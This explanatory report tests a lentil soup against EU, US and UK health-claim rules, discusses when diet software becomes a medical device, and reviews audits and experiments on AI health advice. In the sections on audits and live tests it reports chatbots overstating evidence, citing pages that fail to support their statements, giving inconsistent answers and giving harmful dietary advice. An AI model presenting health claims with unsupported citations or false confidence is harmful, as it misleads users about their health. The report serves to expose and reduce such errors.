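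**Plants and herbs.** EFSA never finished assessing thousands of claims about botanical substances, the legal term for plants and herbs. NutraIngredients (2026) counted 2,087 still waiting in January 2026. Many companies had treated this "on hold" status as permission to use the claims.

The Court of Justice corrected this on 30 April 2025, in *Novel Nutriology GmbH v Verband Sozialer Wettbewerb eV* (2025). A German company had advertised a supplement with "mood-enhancing saffron extract", citing an open study of 50 people in which 77% felt an improvement in emotional balance after two weeks. Participants in an open study know what they are taking, and without a comparison group there is no way to know how many would have felt better anyway. Since 77% of 50 is 38.5 people, some participants probably dropped out or didn't answer.

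The Court ruled that such claims stay banned until the Commission has authorised them, unless the regulation's transitional rules apply. It considered this a proportionate limit on the freedom to do business. In a commentary on the case, Parziale (2025) explains that the delay in authorisation does not justify making the claims in the meantime.

The exception covers more claims than the headline of the Court's press release, *Advertising using health claims relating to botanical substances is currently prohibited* (2025), suggests. Companies may keep making pending claims about the body's functions, such as digestion, under their own responsibility if the claims meet the regulation's other requirements and national law. They may keep making claims about mood or weight only if the claims were in use before the regulation and went through the right procedure in time. For claims that no member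 state had evaluated, companies had to apply before 19 January 2008, and Novel Nutriology did not. A recommender that sells saffron alongside a risotto recipe should therefore not mention mood.

### Testing the lentil soup for "source of iron"

A food is a source of a vitamin or mineral if it contains a "significant amount". Annex XIII of *Regulation (EU) No 1169/2011* sets that at 15% of a reference value per 100 g for foods other than drinks. The reference value for iron is 14 mg, so the threshold is 2.1 mg per 100 g. The soup has 1.4 mg per 100 g, or 10% of the reference value, so it is not a source of iron. The range calculated for natural variation, 4.0 to 7.1 mg a portion or 1.0 to 1.8 mg per 100 g, is also below the threshold.

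The other nutrients give mixed results.

| Claim | EU test | Soup | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of iron | 2.1 mg per 100 g | 1.4 mg | No |
| Source of vitamin C | 12 mg per 100 g | 7.1 mg | No |
| Source of folate | 30 µg per 100 g | About 39 µg from the lentils alone | Yes |
| High fibre | 6 g per 100 g or 3 g per 100 kcal | 2.2 g; 3.2 g per 100 kcal | Yes |
| High protein | 20% of energy from protein | 22% | Yes |
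| Low salt | At most 0.12 g of sodium per 100 g | 0.19 g | No |

The folate figure uses USDA's 479 µg per 100 g of dry lentils and the 65% that remains after a short simmer. The permitted list includes seven claims for iron, among them "Iron contributes to the reduction of tiredness and fatigue", but all seven require the food to be a source of iron, and the soup doesn't qualify. The list has the same claim about tiredness for folate, and the soup has enough folate to use it. A seller could therefore legally advertise the soup as helping to reduce tiredness because of its folate, but not because of its iron.

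The annex has a second test for packages that hold a single portion, which must contain at least 15% of the reference value. For iron, that is 2.1 mg. A 400 g pot of the soup for one person has 5.5 mg, so it could carry "source of iron" and even "high in iron", which requires 4.2 mg. The "high" claim is less certain, because the calculated range for the pot starts at 4.0 mg. A 1,600 g family tub of the same soup could carry neither claim, because it holds several portions.

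A recipe has no package, so the rule doesn't fit it neatly. The cautious choice for a developer is the test per 100 g, which makes the cooked weight very important. Software that leaves out the added water and divides the iron by 936 g instead of 1,600 g gets 2.4 mg per 100 g and prints an illegal "source of iron" claim. If the cook had boiled the pot down to about 1,050 g, the claim would be accurate.

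The test does not account for how much iron the body absorbs, although another article requires the nutrient to be in a form the body can use. Nor does it account for who is eating. The single pot would also count as high in potassium, with about 950 mg against the 600 mg required, but that much could harm someone on dialysis.

The seven iron claims have a different basis from the cocoa claim. For essential nutrients, EFSA accepts the established effects of deficiency as evidence, without requiring a trial of each food. The claim about tiredness therefore matters most for people who lack iron. EFSA's *Scientific Opinion on the substantiation of health claims related to iron* (2010) also covers iron and the "activity of heart, liver and muscles", a phrase too vague to test, and no such claim is on the list.

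### The United States and the United Kingdom

American law offers sellers more routes, with different demands for evidence.

| Type of statement | Example | What the seller needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrient content claim | "Good source of iron" | 10 to 19% of the Daily Value in a standard amount of the food |
| Authorised health claim | Soluble fibre from oats may reduce the risk of heart disease | FDA approval, based on significant scientific agreement among experts |
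| Qualified health claim | High-flavanol cocoa powder and heart disease | A letter from FDA saying it won't object, and a disclaimer about weak evidence |
| Structure/function claim | "Calcium builds strong bones" | Evidence that it is true, but no approval |
| Disease treatment claim | "Cures anaemia" | Approval as a drug |

The FDA's standard amount for soup is 245 g. That much of this soup contains 3.4 mg of iron, or 19% of the 18 mg Daily Value, so an American seller could call it a good source of iron, although it fails the European test.

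Qualified claims exist because of *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), in which a US appeals court held that free speech protections prevent FDA from banning a weakly supported health claim outright if a disclaimer would stop it from misleading people. One such claim covers tomatoes, an ingredient of the soup. Since 2005 FDA has allowed labels to say that very limited and preliminary research suggests that eating half a cup to a cup of tomatoes a week may reduce the risk of prostate cancer, followed by FDA's view that there is little evidence for this. FDA refused any claim for lycopene, the red pigment in tomatoes that was supposed to explain the effect, whereas a list of "anti-cancer molecules" counts the compounds and ignores the food.

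FDA has a separate definition of "healthy", which it revised in December 2024. To qualify, a food must contain enough from a recommended group, such as vegetables or whole grains, and stay within limits for added sugar, saturated fat and sodium. Companies have until February 2028 to comply. The highest sodium limit, for a full meal, is 690 mg. The soup has 758 mg a bowl, so a company couldn't label it "healthy", although its Nutri-Score is A. With 5 g of salt in the pot instead of 6 g, it would have about 660 mg.

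The FDA covers labels, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers most advertising, including apps. The FTC requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for health claims. Under its 2022 guidance on health products, this generally means randomised controlled trials in people, and the studies must match the product, the dose and the people in the advertisement. The FTC applied this standard to POM Wonderful, which had advertised pomegranate juice for heart disease and prostate cancer based on its own research. In 2015 an appeals court upheld the FTC's ruling. It rejected the FTC's requirement of two randomised trials but agreed that disease claims need at least one good one, which a benefit computed only from a recipe's nutrient data does not have.

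Great Britain kept the EU regulation when it left the bloc but has run its own register of claims since 2021 (Mills & Reeve, *'On-hold' botanical claims*, 2025). The reference value for iron is still 14 mg, so the soup doesn't qualify there either. New EU authorisations, such as the kiwifruit claim, don't automatically apply in Great Britain. Northern Ireland largely follows the EU rules.

### When software writes the claim

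Regulation 1924/2006 applies to "commercial communications" in the labelling, presentation or advertising of foods. A recital in the preamble, which explains the law's purpose, excludes dietary guidelines from health authorities and non-commercial information in the press and in scientific publications, but does not mention chatbots (*Regulation (EC) No 1924/2006*).

In a 2016 case about a letter to doctors promoting vitamin D drops, the Court of Justice read the term broadly, to include messages that promote a food directly or indirectly. No court seems to have applied this reading to AI output, so the answers below are inferences from the definitions.

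| Who produces the remark "lentils fight fatigue" | Does the EU claims regulation apply? |
|---|---|
| A general chatbot with nothing to sell in that conversation | Probably not |
| A subscription recipe app that sells no food | Probably not to the food, but consumer law covers what the app promises about itself |
| An app that earns commission when the user buys the ingredients | Unsettled; probably yes if the remark promotes the linked product |
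| A supermarket's assistant recommending its own soup | Yes |
| A brand that pays for its recipe to appear first | Very probably yes |

The same sentence can therefore be lawful in one context and unlawful in another, and software can move between the two in one conversation. For example, someone might ask ChatGPT why they are tired, get a lentil recipe, and send the shopping list to Instacart. A remark about fatigue that began as information may then appear next to a purchase button.

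If a retailer's assistant makes a health claim, the retailer will find it hard to blame the model, because the regulation puts the duty to justify a claim on the food business that makes it, with no exemption for text nobody reviewed. The nearest ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), comes from another industry. A Canadian small-claims tribunal held the airline responsible after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a refund, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind European courts, but there seems little reason for them to accept the same argument about a health claim.

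The company that supplies the model is further from the sale, but it might share responsibility if it sold the tool for writing product claims. No food regulator appears to have settled this question.

In practice, ordinary code should choose the health claims, rather than leaving the model to compose them freely. The code can test the recipe against the annex, select the permitted sentences and pass them to the model with their conditions attached. The law allows some rewording if the meaning stays the same, but a model prompted to sound friendly will turn "contributes to the reduction of tiredness" into "will boost your energy", which is a different claim. A filter should then check the finished text for disease names.

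The words used to describe a product can change its legal category. Haslam (2026), in *Belgium outlines health claim rules that could classify supplements as medicines*, reports that Belgium's medicines agency has published guidance on wording and images that could legally turn a food supplement into a medicine, covering subjects such as digestion, immunity and sleep. The guidance isn't binding, and the agency judges each product by its overall presentation. An AI system that writes thousands of product descriptions could cause a supplement to be classed as a medicine without anyone in the company noticing the wording responsible.

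### When diet software becomes a medical device

Software that makes claims about a user's disease may need approval as a medical device. US law excludes software from the definition of a device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. In its 6 January guidance, *General Wellness* (2026), FDA adds that it does not intend to enforce device rules against low-risk products that mention a disease, if it is well accepted that a healthy lifestyle may reduce the risk of that disease or help people live with it.

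| Message in a diet app | Likely position under the guidance |
|---|---|
| "This plan supports a healthy weight" | General wellness |
| "A healthy weight and balanced diet may help you live well with type 2 diabetes" | General wellness; FDA gives nearly the same example for a calorie tracker |
| "This menu will treat your obesity" | Not general wellness |
| "Your potassium is high, so eat no more than 2,000 mg today" | Not general wellness, because it directs the management of a condition |

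The guidance isn't entirely consistent. Any reference to a specific disease disqualifies a product that estimates blood pressure or glucose with sensors, while the calorie tracker may name two diseases. The stricter rule is probably meant for products with sensors. A diet app that also reads a glucose monitor would have to satisfy both rules.

Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* describes an intent to relax restrictions, while Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* argues that the new documents add some flexibility but aren't wholesale revisions. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* concludes that FDA regulation won't apply as long as a company claims only wellness uses, such as nutrition, for people without a disease. Under all three readings, the wellness policy doesn't cover the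 kidney patient's meal planner. FDA also notes that fitting the policy doesn't show that a product is safe or effective.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, prevent, monitor or treat disease, but not if it is intended for lifestyle and well-being. If device software gives information used to make treatment decisions, an independent body usually has to assess it before sale. Because the definition includes prevention, a developer who advertises recipes as preventing diabetes risks breaking the device rules even where the food rules don't apply.

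In *Snitem* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that software which uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device for that function. The software in the case was for doctors, but a recipe app that warns a warfarin user about spinach does something similar. The safest app for people with kidney disease stores and enforces their clinic's limits, but it is also the most likely to need assessment as a medical device. This gives companies an incentive to avoid the cost of assessment by asking nothing about illness and printing a disclaimer, which protects the company better than the user.

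### Enforcement so far

As of December 2026, no regulator appears to have penalised a company for a health claim that an AI system wrote about a recipe.

- In July 2025 FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, over a feature that estimated blood pressure. WHOOP considered it a wellness feature, and FDA considered it an unapproved device. The January 2026 guidance then made room for some such estimates.
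- In 2022 the FTC and the US Justice Department settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, its diet app for children. WW paid $1.5 million and had to delete algorithms built on children's data. The case was about privacy, not about the advice.
- In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In testing on general text it scored 53%. The same rule would apply to a photo app that advertises the accuracy of its calorie counts.
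- In 2024 the UK's Advertising Standards Authority ruled against advertisements for the nutrition company ZOE because they hid the fact that the businessman praising it was an investor.

In Germany, competitors and their trade associations do much of the enforcing of health-claim rules. A trade association sent Novel Nutriology a formal notice in October 2019 and then sued. The Court of Justice ruled in April 2025, five and a half years after the notice. Such lawsuits work against a company with a fixed slogan on its website, but a chatbot's claim may appear only once, on one person's screen, where a competitor will rarely see it. To find such claims, regulators would need logs of the chatbot's output or would have to question it themselves.

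### Would stricter rules suppress useful advice?

Companies can fairly complain about the cost and time of getting a claim approved. The regulation gives the Commission two months after EFSA's opinion to submit a draft decision, but the kiwifruit claim took more than four years to gain approval. It was one of three claims that the Commission approved in five years, according to Fresh Fruit Portal's *In a first for fresh produce, Zespri scores EU-approved health claim*. Few lentil growers could fund 15 years of research, and once a claim is on the list, competitors can generally use it too.

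A British trade body quoted in Nutritional Outlook's *EU Botanical health claims are stalled, but for how long?* thinks herbal companies would find it "difficult, if not impossible" to supply the sort of human trials EFSA expects. One proposal is to accept evidence of traditional use. Citeline's *European Commission Must Decide If 'Traditional Use' Can Break Botanicals Deadlock* describes a paper for the European Parliament by Alie de Boer and Karin Lenssen, who want a decision and point out the legal problems. EU law already accepts 30 years of use as evidence for herbal medicines, so the same plant can carry a claim as a medicine that it can't carry as a food. But long use is better evidence that a plant is safe than that it works, since people used many ineffective remedies for centuries.

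The rules also sometimes favour less healthy foods. A sugary cereal with added iron can carry the claim that iron helps reduce tiredness, while a home-style lentil soup sold in a family tub cannot. Most authorised claims concern single nutrients, because these are easier to define and test, but the best dietary evidence is about whole patterns of eating.

Defenders of strict rules can point to the saffron advertisement as an example of what companies publish when they think nobody will check. The beta-carotene case is more serious because a claim based on the observational studies would have encouraged smokers to take a supplement that raised their risk of lung cancer. Software worsens both problems because it can write a plausible health claim for any ingredient in a second.

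Strict rules on health claims silence less good advice than it may seem, at least from software that sells no food. Because the regulation restricts sellers, such an app can already tell a tired user that lentils contain iron, that low iron is one common cause of tiredness and that a blood test would show whether theirs is low. The regulation's exemption for non-commercial information was written for newspapers and health ministries, but it now probably covers chatbots that answer health questions for hundreds of millions of people a week. If lawmakers tighten anything, they would do better to restrict these systems' promises about disease than ordinary cooking advice, and requiring records of what the software told people would help more than a longer list of banned words.

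## Telling consumers what a computed result means

Software that sells no food has wide legal freedom in what it tells users about health, so the wording is largely up to its developer. Suppose a recipe app prints this about the lentil soup:

> Health score 94. This evidence-based soup packs 5.53 mg of iron to beat tiredness and prevent anaemia.

A link below it leads to the 2012 trial of iron tablets in tired women. The line is invented, but real products use similar ones. The app has only added up the iron in the ingredients.

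### How a calculation comes to sound established

The soup's iron content was calculated by multiplying table values, so the two decimals may mislead consumers into thinking that someone measured it. The calculated range for a bowl is 4.0 to 7.1 mg. The score of 94 resembles an exam mark, but it depends on the developer's choices about which nutrients count, and consumers can't see those choices in the number. "Evidence-based" may be true only of the app's formula for energy needs. The link to a trial is probably the most persuasive part, although the trial tested a much larger dose of iron than a bowl of soup provides.

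Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, measured how often cited pages support the text in Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 health questions from a public benchmark and got a summary for 96.4% of them. They estimate that the cited pages supported about 57% of the statements that cited them (95% confidence interval 45 to 69%). A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Summaries without any citations scored about as well against doctors' criteria as summaries with them, so a link did not indicate that an answer was right.

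For general searches, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports clear support for 84.6% of 98,020 claims. The two studies checked claims differently, so the gap may not be entirely due to the health topic.

A chatbot's tone adds to the effect. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 chatbot replies about problems such as heartburn and chest pain. About half the replies had tentative wording, but participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident either way.

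AI answers to everyday health questions also almost never state that the answer is unknown, according to *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?* (McNeil, 2026). McNeil has an interest in this claim as the founder of Metafact, a company that offers its own answers to such questions.

The invented line about the soup is also hard to dismiss because it is partly true. The soup does contain iron, and a lack of iron can cause anaemia. In *Cancer misinformation, social media, and the need for trusted evidence*, Gordon-Dseagu and Matson of World Cancer Research Fund International say that health misinformation commonly combines partial truths with missing context and exaggeration.

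### What tests of live products found

The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a US consumer group that takes no donations from industry or government, asked ChatGPT which foods lower the risk of six health problems, including breast, pancreatic and prostate cancer. When it repeated the question about pancreatic cancer several times, mushrooms, onions and garlic appeared in only some of the lists, although the evidence on garlic can't have changed between answers.

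ChatGPT recommended fruit and vegetables, especially those from the cabbage family, to prevent breast cancer from returning. It gave evidence only when CSPI asked for it, citing a pooled study of 11,390 women that found no significant link between cabbage-family vegetables and recurrence, and a trial of 3,088 survivors in which eating more fruit and vegetables brought no benefit.

In CSPI's test, ChatGPT recommended oily fish for joint pain but missed a five-year trial in which 1,398 people with knee pain took fish oil or a placebo daily and the two groups ended up with similar pain. Some of ChatGPT's links were broken, and one meant for a study of zinc and hair loss led to a study of selenium in rats. CSPI doesn't report which version of ChatGPT it used or how many questions it asked, so readers can't work out an error rate from the test.

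For 2,065 of the questions in the study by Agnoli's team, doctors had listed specific wrong or potentially harmful statements that a good answer should avoid. Google's summaries made at least one of these statements in 22.2% of those cases. An AI model did the grading, though it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agree with one another. The questions cover all of medicine and are longer than most searches, so the rate for recipe questions could be higher or lower.

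The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported in January that, among other errors, a Google AI summary had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect", according to Search Engine Journal, and said that it could leave patients too weak for treatment. Google replied that many of the newspaper's examples came from incomplete screenshots and that the vast majority of its summaries are factual.

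In early 2026 the US government began promoting a nutrition chatbot on its website realfood.gov. The question box sends users to Grok, xAI's chatbot. For the article *RFK Jr. Says Americans Need More Protein. His Grok-Powered Food Website Disagrees*, Mullin (2026) asked Grok how much protein to eat. It recommended 0.8 g per kilogram of body weight, while the guidelines on the same website call for 1.2 to 1.6 g.

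When Mullin mentioned strength training, Grok's answer moved closer to the guidelines. A user who saw only one of the two figures would not know about the other. Grok's basic answers were mostly sound, but it handled dangerous questions much worse. 404 Media's *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum* gives an example in its title. Alyssa Moran, a nutrition policy researcher quoted in STAT News' *We tested the government's official new AI nutrition tool*, thinks such tools need far more testing before a government promotes them.

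TechRadar's *‘This is a neverending fight’* describes Reddit users whose Google Health food logs overstated the calories in eggs and understated those in Greek yoghurt. One user also found many wrong values in the underlying food database. People with accurate logs have little reason to post, so these complaints can't show how common the errors are. They do show that some users check the figures, at least for foods whose calories they already know, but few people could spot a wrong figure for folate.

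### How people read scores and health claims

People tend to judge a food as healthier overall because of one good feature, an effect researchers call a health halo. *Beyond Nutrient Profiling* gives the example of foods sold as high in protein that also contain a lot of sugar or salt. The feature doesn't have to concern nutrition. According to *The ‘healthy = sustainable’ heuristic*, people think organic chocolate cookies have fewer calories than ordinary ones.

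Expectations also affect how people read accurate figures. *Category bias and front-of-package labelling* reports experiments in which people interpreted the same nutrition information differently depending on whether they thought the product belonged to a healthy category. A salt figure that would put someone off a pizza may therefore seem acceptable on a lentil soup.

A good grade can make a food's health halo stronger. *Front-of-pack labeling and perceived nutritional quality in adults* compared Nutri-Score with warning labels, which flag excesses of nutrients such as salt or sugar. Nutri-Score seemed to make some products look healthier than they were, and the warnings corrected more wrong impressions. Most participants were young, well-educated women, and everyone saw the labels in the same order, so seeing one may have affected how they judged the next. Still, it would be sensible to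 show the soup's A grade next to its salt content of 1.9 g a bowl.

Claims also affect what people choose. In 2017 Kaur and colleagues combined 17 studies and found that the odds of someone buying or eating a food were about 75% higher if it carried a health-related claim. The evidence that claims make people eat more is weaker. In a 2009 experiment by Provencher and colleagues, women ate about 35% more oatmeal cookies when the researchers described them as a healthy snack than when they described them as an unhealthy one. In a similar 2012 experiment by Gravel and colleagues, participants also rated the "healthy" cookies as healthier but did not eat more of them.

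If the larger effect applied to the soup, someone would eat 540 g instead of 400 g and get 2.6 g of salt. None of these experiments tested a score an app computed for a recipe.

### What disclaimers and ranges change

Google's main safeguard for its AI health features is a line of small print. Google's *A new era for your wellness* says the features are not for medical purposes and tells users to "Check responses for accuracy". Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that the company gives too little prominence to warnings that its medical summaries may be wrong.

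Many people don't notice a line saying that AI wrote a text. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, asked 774 German adults to read a short text by ChatGPT on diets, supplements or snacks. For half of them, a sentence directly below the text said that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it, but only 41.5% of that group noticed. The sentence made no difference to how trustworthy people found the text or whether they intended to follow it. A nutrition scientist had checked that the texts were correct, so trusting them was reasonable.

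Denecke and Gabarron also showed participants wrong advice. Most recognised it, but 11% to 36%, depending on the scenario, agreed that it was accurate, with the highest figure for a headache with disturbed vision. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The study can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer because it didn't vary tone, accuracy and disclaimers independently. The researchers also decided which replies were wrong themselves, without a clinician. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a survey of only 52 people, found no significant effect of where a disclaimer appeared, and some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty.

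Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran the best experiment on warnings, published as *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. They randomly assigned 500 US adults to one of five versions of a website. A control group of 116 saw only the usual warning that "AI can make mistakes". The other 384 first read cards that each described one risk of AI, with an example conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with it. In some versions the risks were specific to health, and in some the cards also explained how language models produce errors.

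| Outcome | Usual disclaimer | Risk cards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 2.73 | −0.45 standard deviations |
| Confidence in deciding when to use AI (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 3.85 | Not significant |
| Preference for AI over web search, medical questions | | | −0.29 standard deviations |
| Preference for AI over web search, healthy lifestyle | | | −0.11, not significant |

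The cards moderately reduced trust, and reduced it more when they were about health. But they didn't make people feel better able to decide when to rely on AI, and they hardly affected the healthy lifestyle category, which includes meal advice. People may see a dinner suggestion as harmless whatever they have read about AI.

Zhou's team measured people's attitudes immediately after they saw the cards and didn't test whether they could tell good answers from bad. Every group saw some warning, so the study also can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" is better than no warning.

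Giving a figure with a range seems to work better than a general warning. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Adding a range to a number lowered trust in it only slightly, while vague wording about uncertainty lowered it more. The experiments used figures on subjects such as unemployment and measured trust rather than behaviour. No published trial appears to have tested whether a range for iron or calories changes what people cook.

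### The evidence of harm

The Guardian's example of needless restriction is serious because people with pancreatic cancer often struggle to keep their weight up, and fat is the most concentrated source of energy. The newspaper documented the advice but not a patient who followed it. The dietitian's patient described earlier, who ate only four foods for months, was harmed, but nobody has published the conversations.

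**False reassurance** means that someone worries less than they should, for example because a soup is graded A or a dialysis plan shows a low potassium total. There is strong evidence that the statements are wrong. In addition to the audits already described, *When AI Gets Nutrition Questions Wrong* (Kaloc, 2026) summarises a BMJ Open study in which researchers put 50 prompts on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to five chatbots and rated nearly half of the answers as problematic. Researchers haven't followed users to see what they did next.

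*The Role of Health Claims on Consumer Behavior and Food Choice*, a review of 71 articles, reports that health claims generally make people more willing to buy a food and to pay more for it, though the effect varies with education and nutrition knowledge. According to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), six chatbots directed people who asked about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. That study was about stem cell treatments, which cost far more than cooking ingredients such as cloves, and it didn't count purchases.

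The most serious possible harm is that someone delays or replaces medical treatment. In 2018 Johnson and colleagues compared 281 US patients who had chosen alternative medicine alone for a curable cancer with 560 similar patients who had standard treatment. Patients in the alternative medicine group were 2.5 times as likely to die during the study period. The patients weren't randomly assigned, and the records don't show which remedies they used or whether software suggested them. But the result shows how dangerous it could be to postpone surgery because of a claim about "anti-cancer ingredients".

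A less dramatic case is probably more common. Someone tired from slow bleeding in the gut might eat lentil soup for three months before seeing a doctor. Case reports would be unlikely to mention the recipe.

Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that harm from AI health guidance is almost invisible at present because no record of it exists outside the company's platform, users have no channel for reporting it, and independent researchers can't measure it. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence of safety, but it doesn't prove widespread harm either. Much of the alarm rests on tests of answers that nobody acted on.

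### How to word a result

A developer can avoid most overstatement by writing each result in the same order.

1. **Say how the figure came about.** "Measured" means that a laboratory analysed the dish. "Calculated" means that software added up table values, and "estimated" that a model judged a photo or supplied the figure itself. "Predicted" is for a health effect that nobody has observed.
2. **Give a range and round it.** For the soup, "4 to 7 mg" is honest and easy to read. Photo apps need much wider ranges. With a typical error of 30%, a 600 kcal estimate becomes roughly 400 to 800 kcal, and some meals will fall outside even that.
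3. **Name the source and its date**, so that someone can look the figure up and a developer can find it again when the database changes.
4. **Keep the contents and the health effect in separate sentences.** "5.5 mg of iron to beat tiredness" joins a calculation to a prediction, and the first lends its credibility to the second.
5. **Let the user correct it.** If someone changes dry lentils to boiled ones, the app should recalculate the calories, the grade and any health statement based on them.

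Google Health added custom food logging in June 2026, according to Sharma's (2026) *Google Health's latest update cleans up nutrition tracking and workout mix-ups*. Corrections help other users too. If 50 people change the calories for the same yoghurt, the record is probably wrong, and whoever maintains the database should be told.

The invented line about the soup can be rewritten for four levels of evidence. The app could use the first two versions today. The last two show how to report studies that don't exist, so their results are made up.

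| Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| Calculation from a food table | "A 400 g bowl contains about 5.5 mg of iron, probably between 4 and 7 mg. We calculated this from US Department of Agriculture figures in December 2026. Tap to change the ingredients." |
| Established role of the nutrient | "Your body needs iron to make red blood cells. A bowl has about a fifth to two fifths of the iron recommended each day for a woman of 30, but the body absorbs only part of it. We don't know if the soup would make you less tired. A blood test can show whether you are low in iron." |
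| Observational study | "In a study of 20,000 adults, people who often ate lentils were less likely to have anaemia. They may also have been healthier in other ways, so we can't say that the lentils were the reason." |
| Randomised trial with a biomarker | "Women with low iron who ate this soup five days a week for 12 weeks had higher iron stores than women who ate a different soup. The trial didn't test whether it prevents anaemia." |

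None of the four versions includes the claim that the soup prevents anaemia. Supporting that claim would require a trial that counted cases of anaemia, and a company selling the soup would still need legal permission to make it. The seller would also have to check the other lines against the rules for claims.

The second version is the longest, so on a small screen the app could hide its first two sentences until the reader taps to see them. The sentence about tiredness and the suggestion of a blood test should stay visible, because a tired reader can act on them.

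### Will people ignore hedged advice?

A reasonable objection is that people want an answer. Many users will prefer an app advertised as giving them more energy within days to one with the message "we don't know if this would help", and some may give up on healthy cooking altogether. Zhou's results lend the objection some support, since the risk cards lowered trust without helping people decide what to do.

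The effect of one soup on tiredness is uncertain, but the advice to eat more beans and vegetables, and to see a doctor about tiredness that lasts for weeks, is not very controversial. An app can hedge the claim about the soup and state the advice firmly: "This is a good dinner. If you've been tired for a month, ask for a blood test." Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers which found that frightening messages worked better when they also told people how to respond.

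Stating uncertainty can also improve decisions. Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions, and some of them could see an AI's answers. When the answers opened with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) found that people deciding whether to salt icy roads chose better, and trusted the weather forecast more, when it included the probability of frost.

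Some users will still leave for the more confident app, but that does less harm than a promise that leads someone to postpone a blood test. The objection is strongest against apps that hedge everything. A warning on every line is probably as easy to overlook as the sentence about ChatGPT that most of König's readers missed, so apps should state uncertainty where it could change a decision. The soup's page needs a sentence about iron and tiredness and, for someone on dialysis, a clear one about potassium, but it can leave out the uncertainty in the vitamin C figure.
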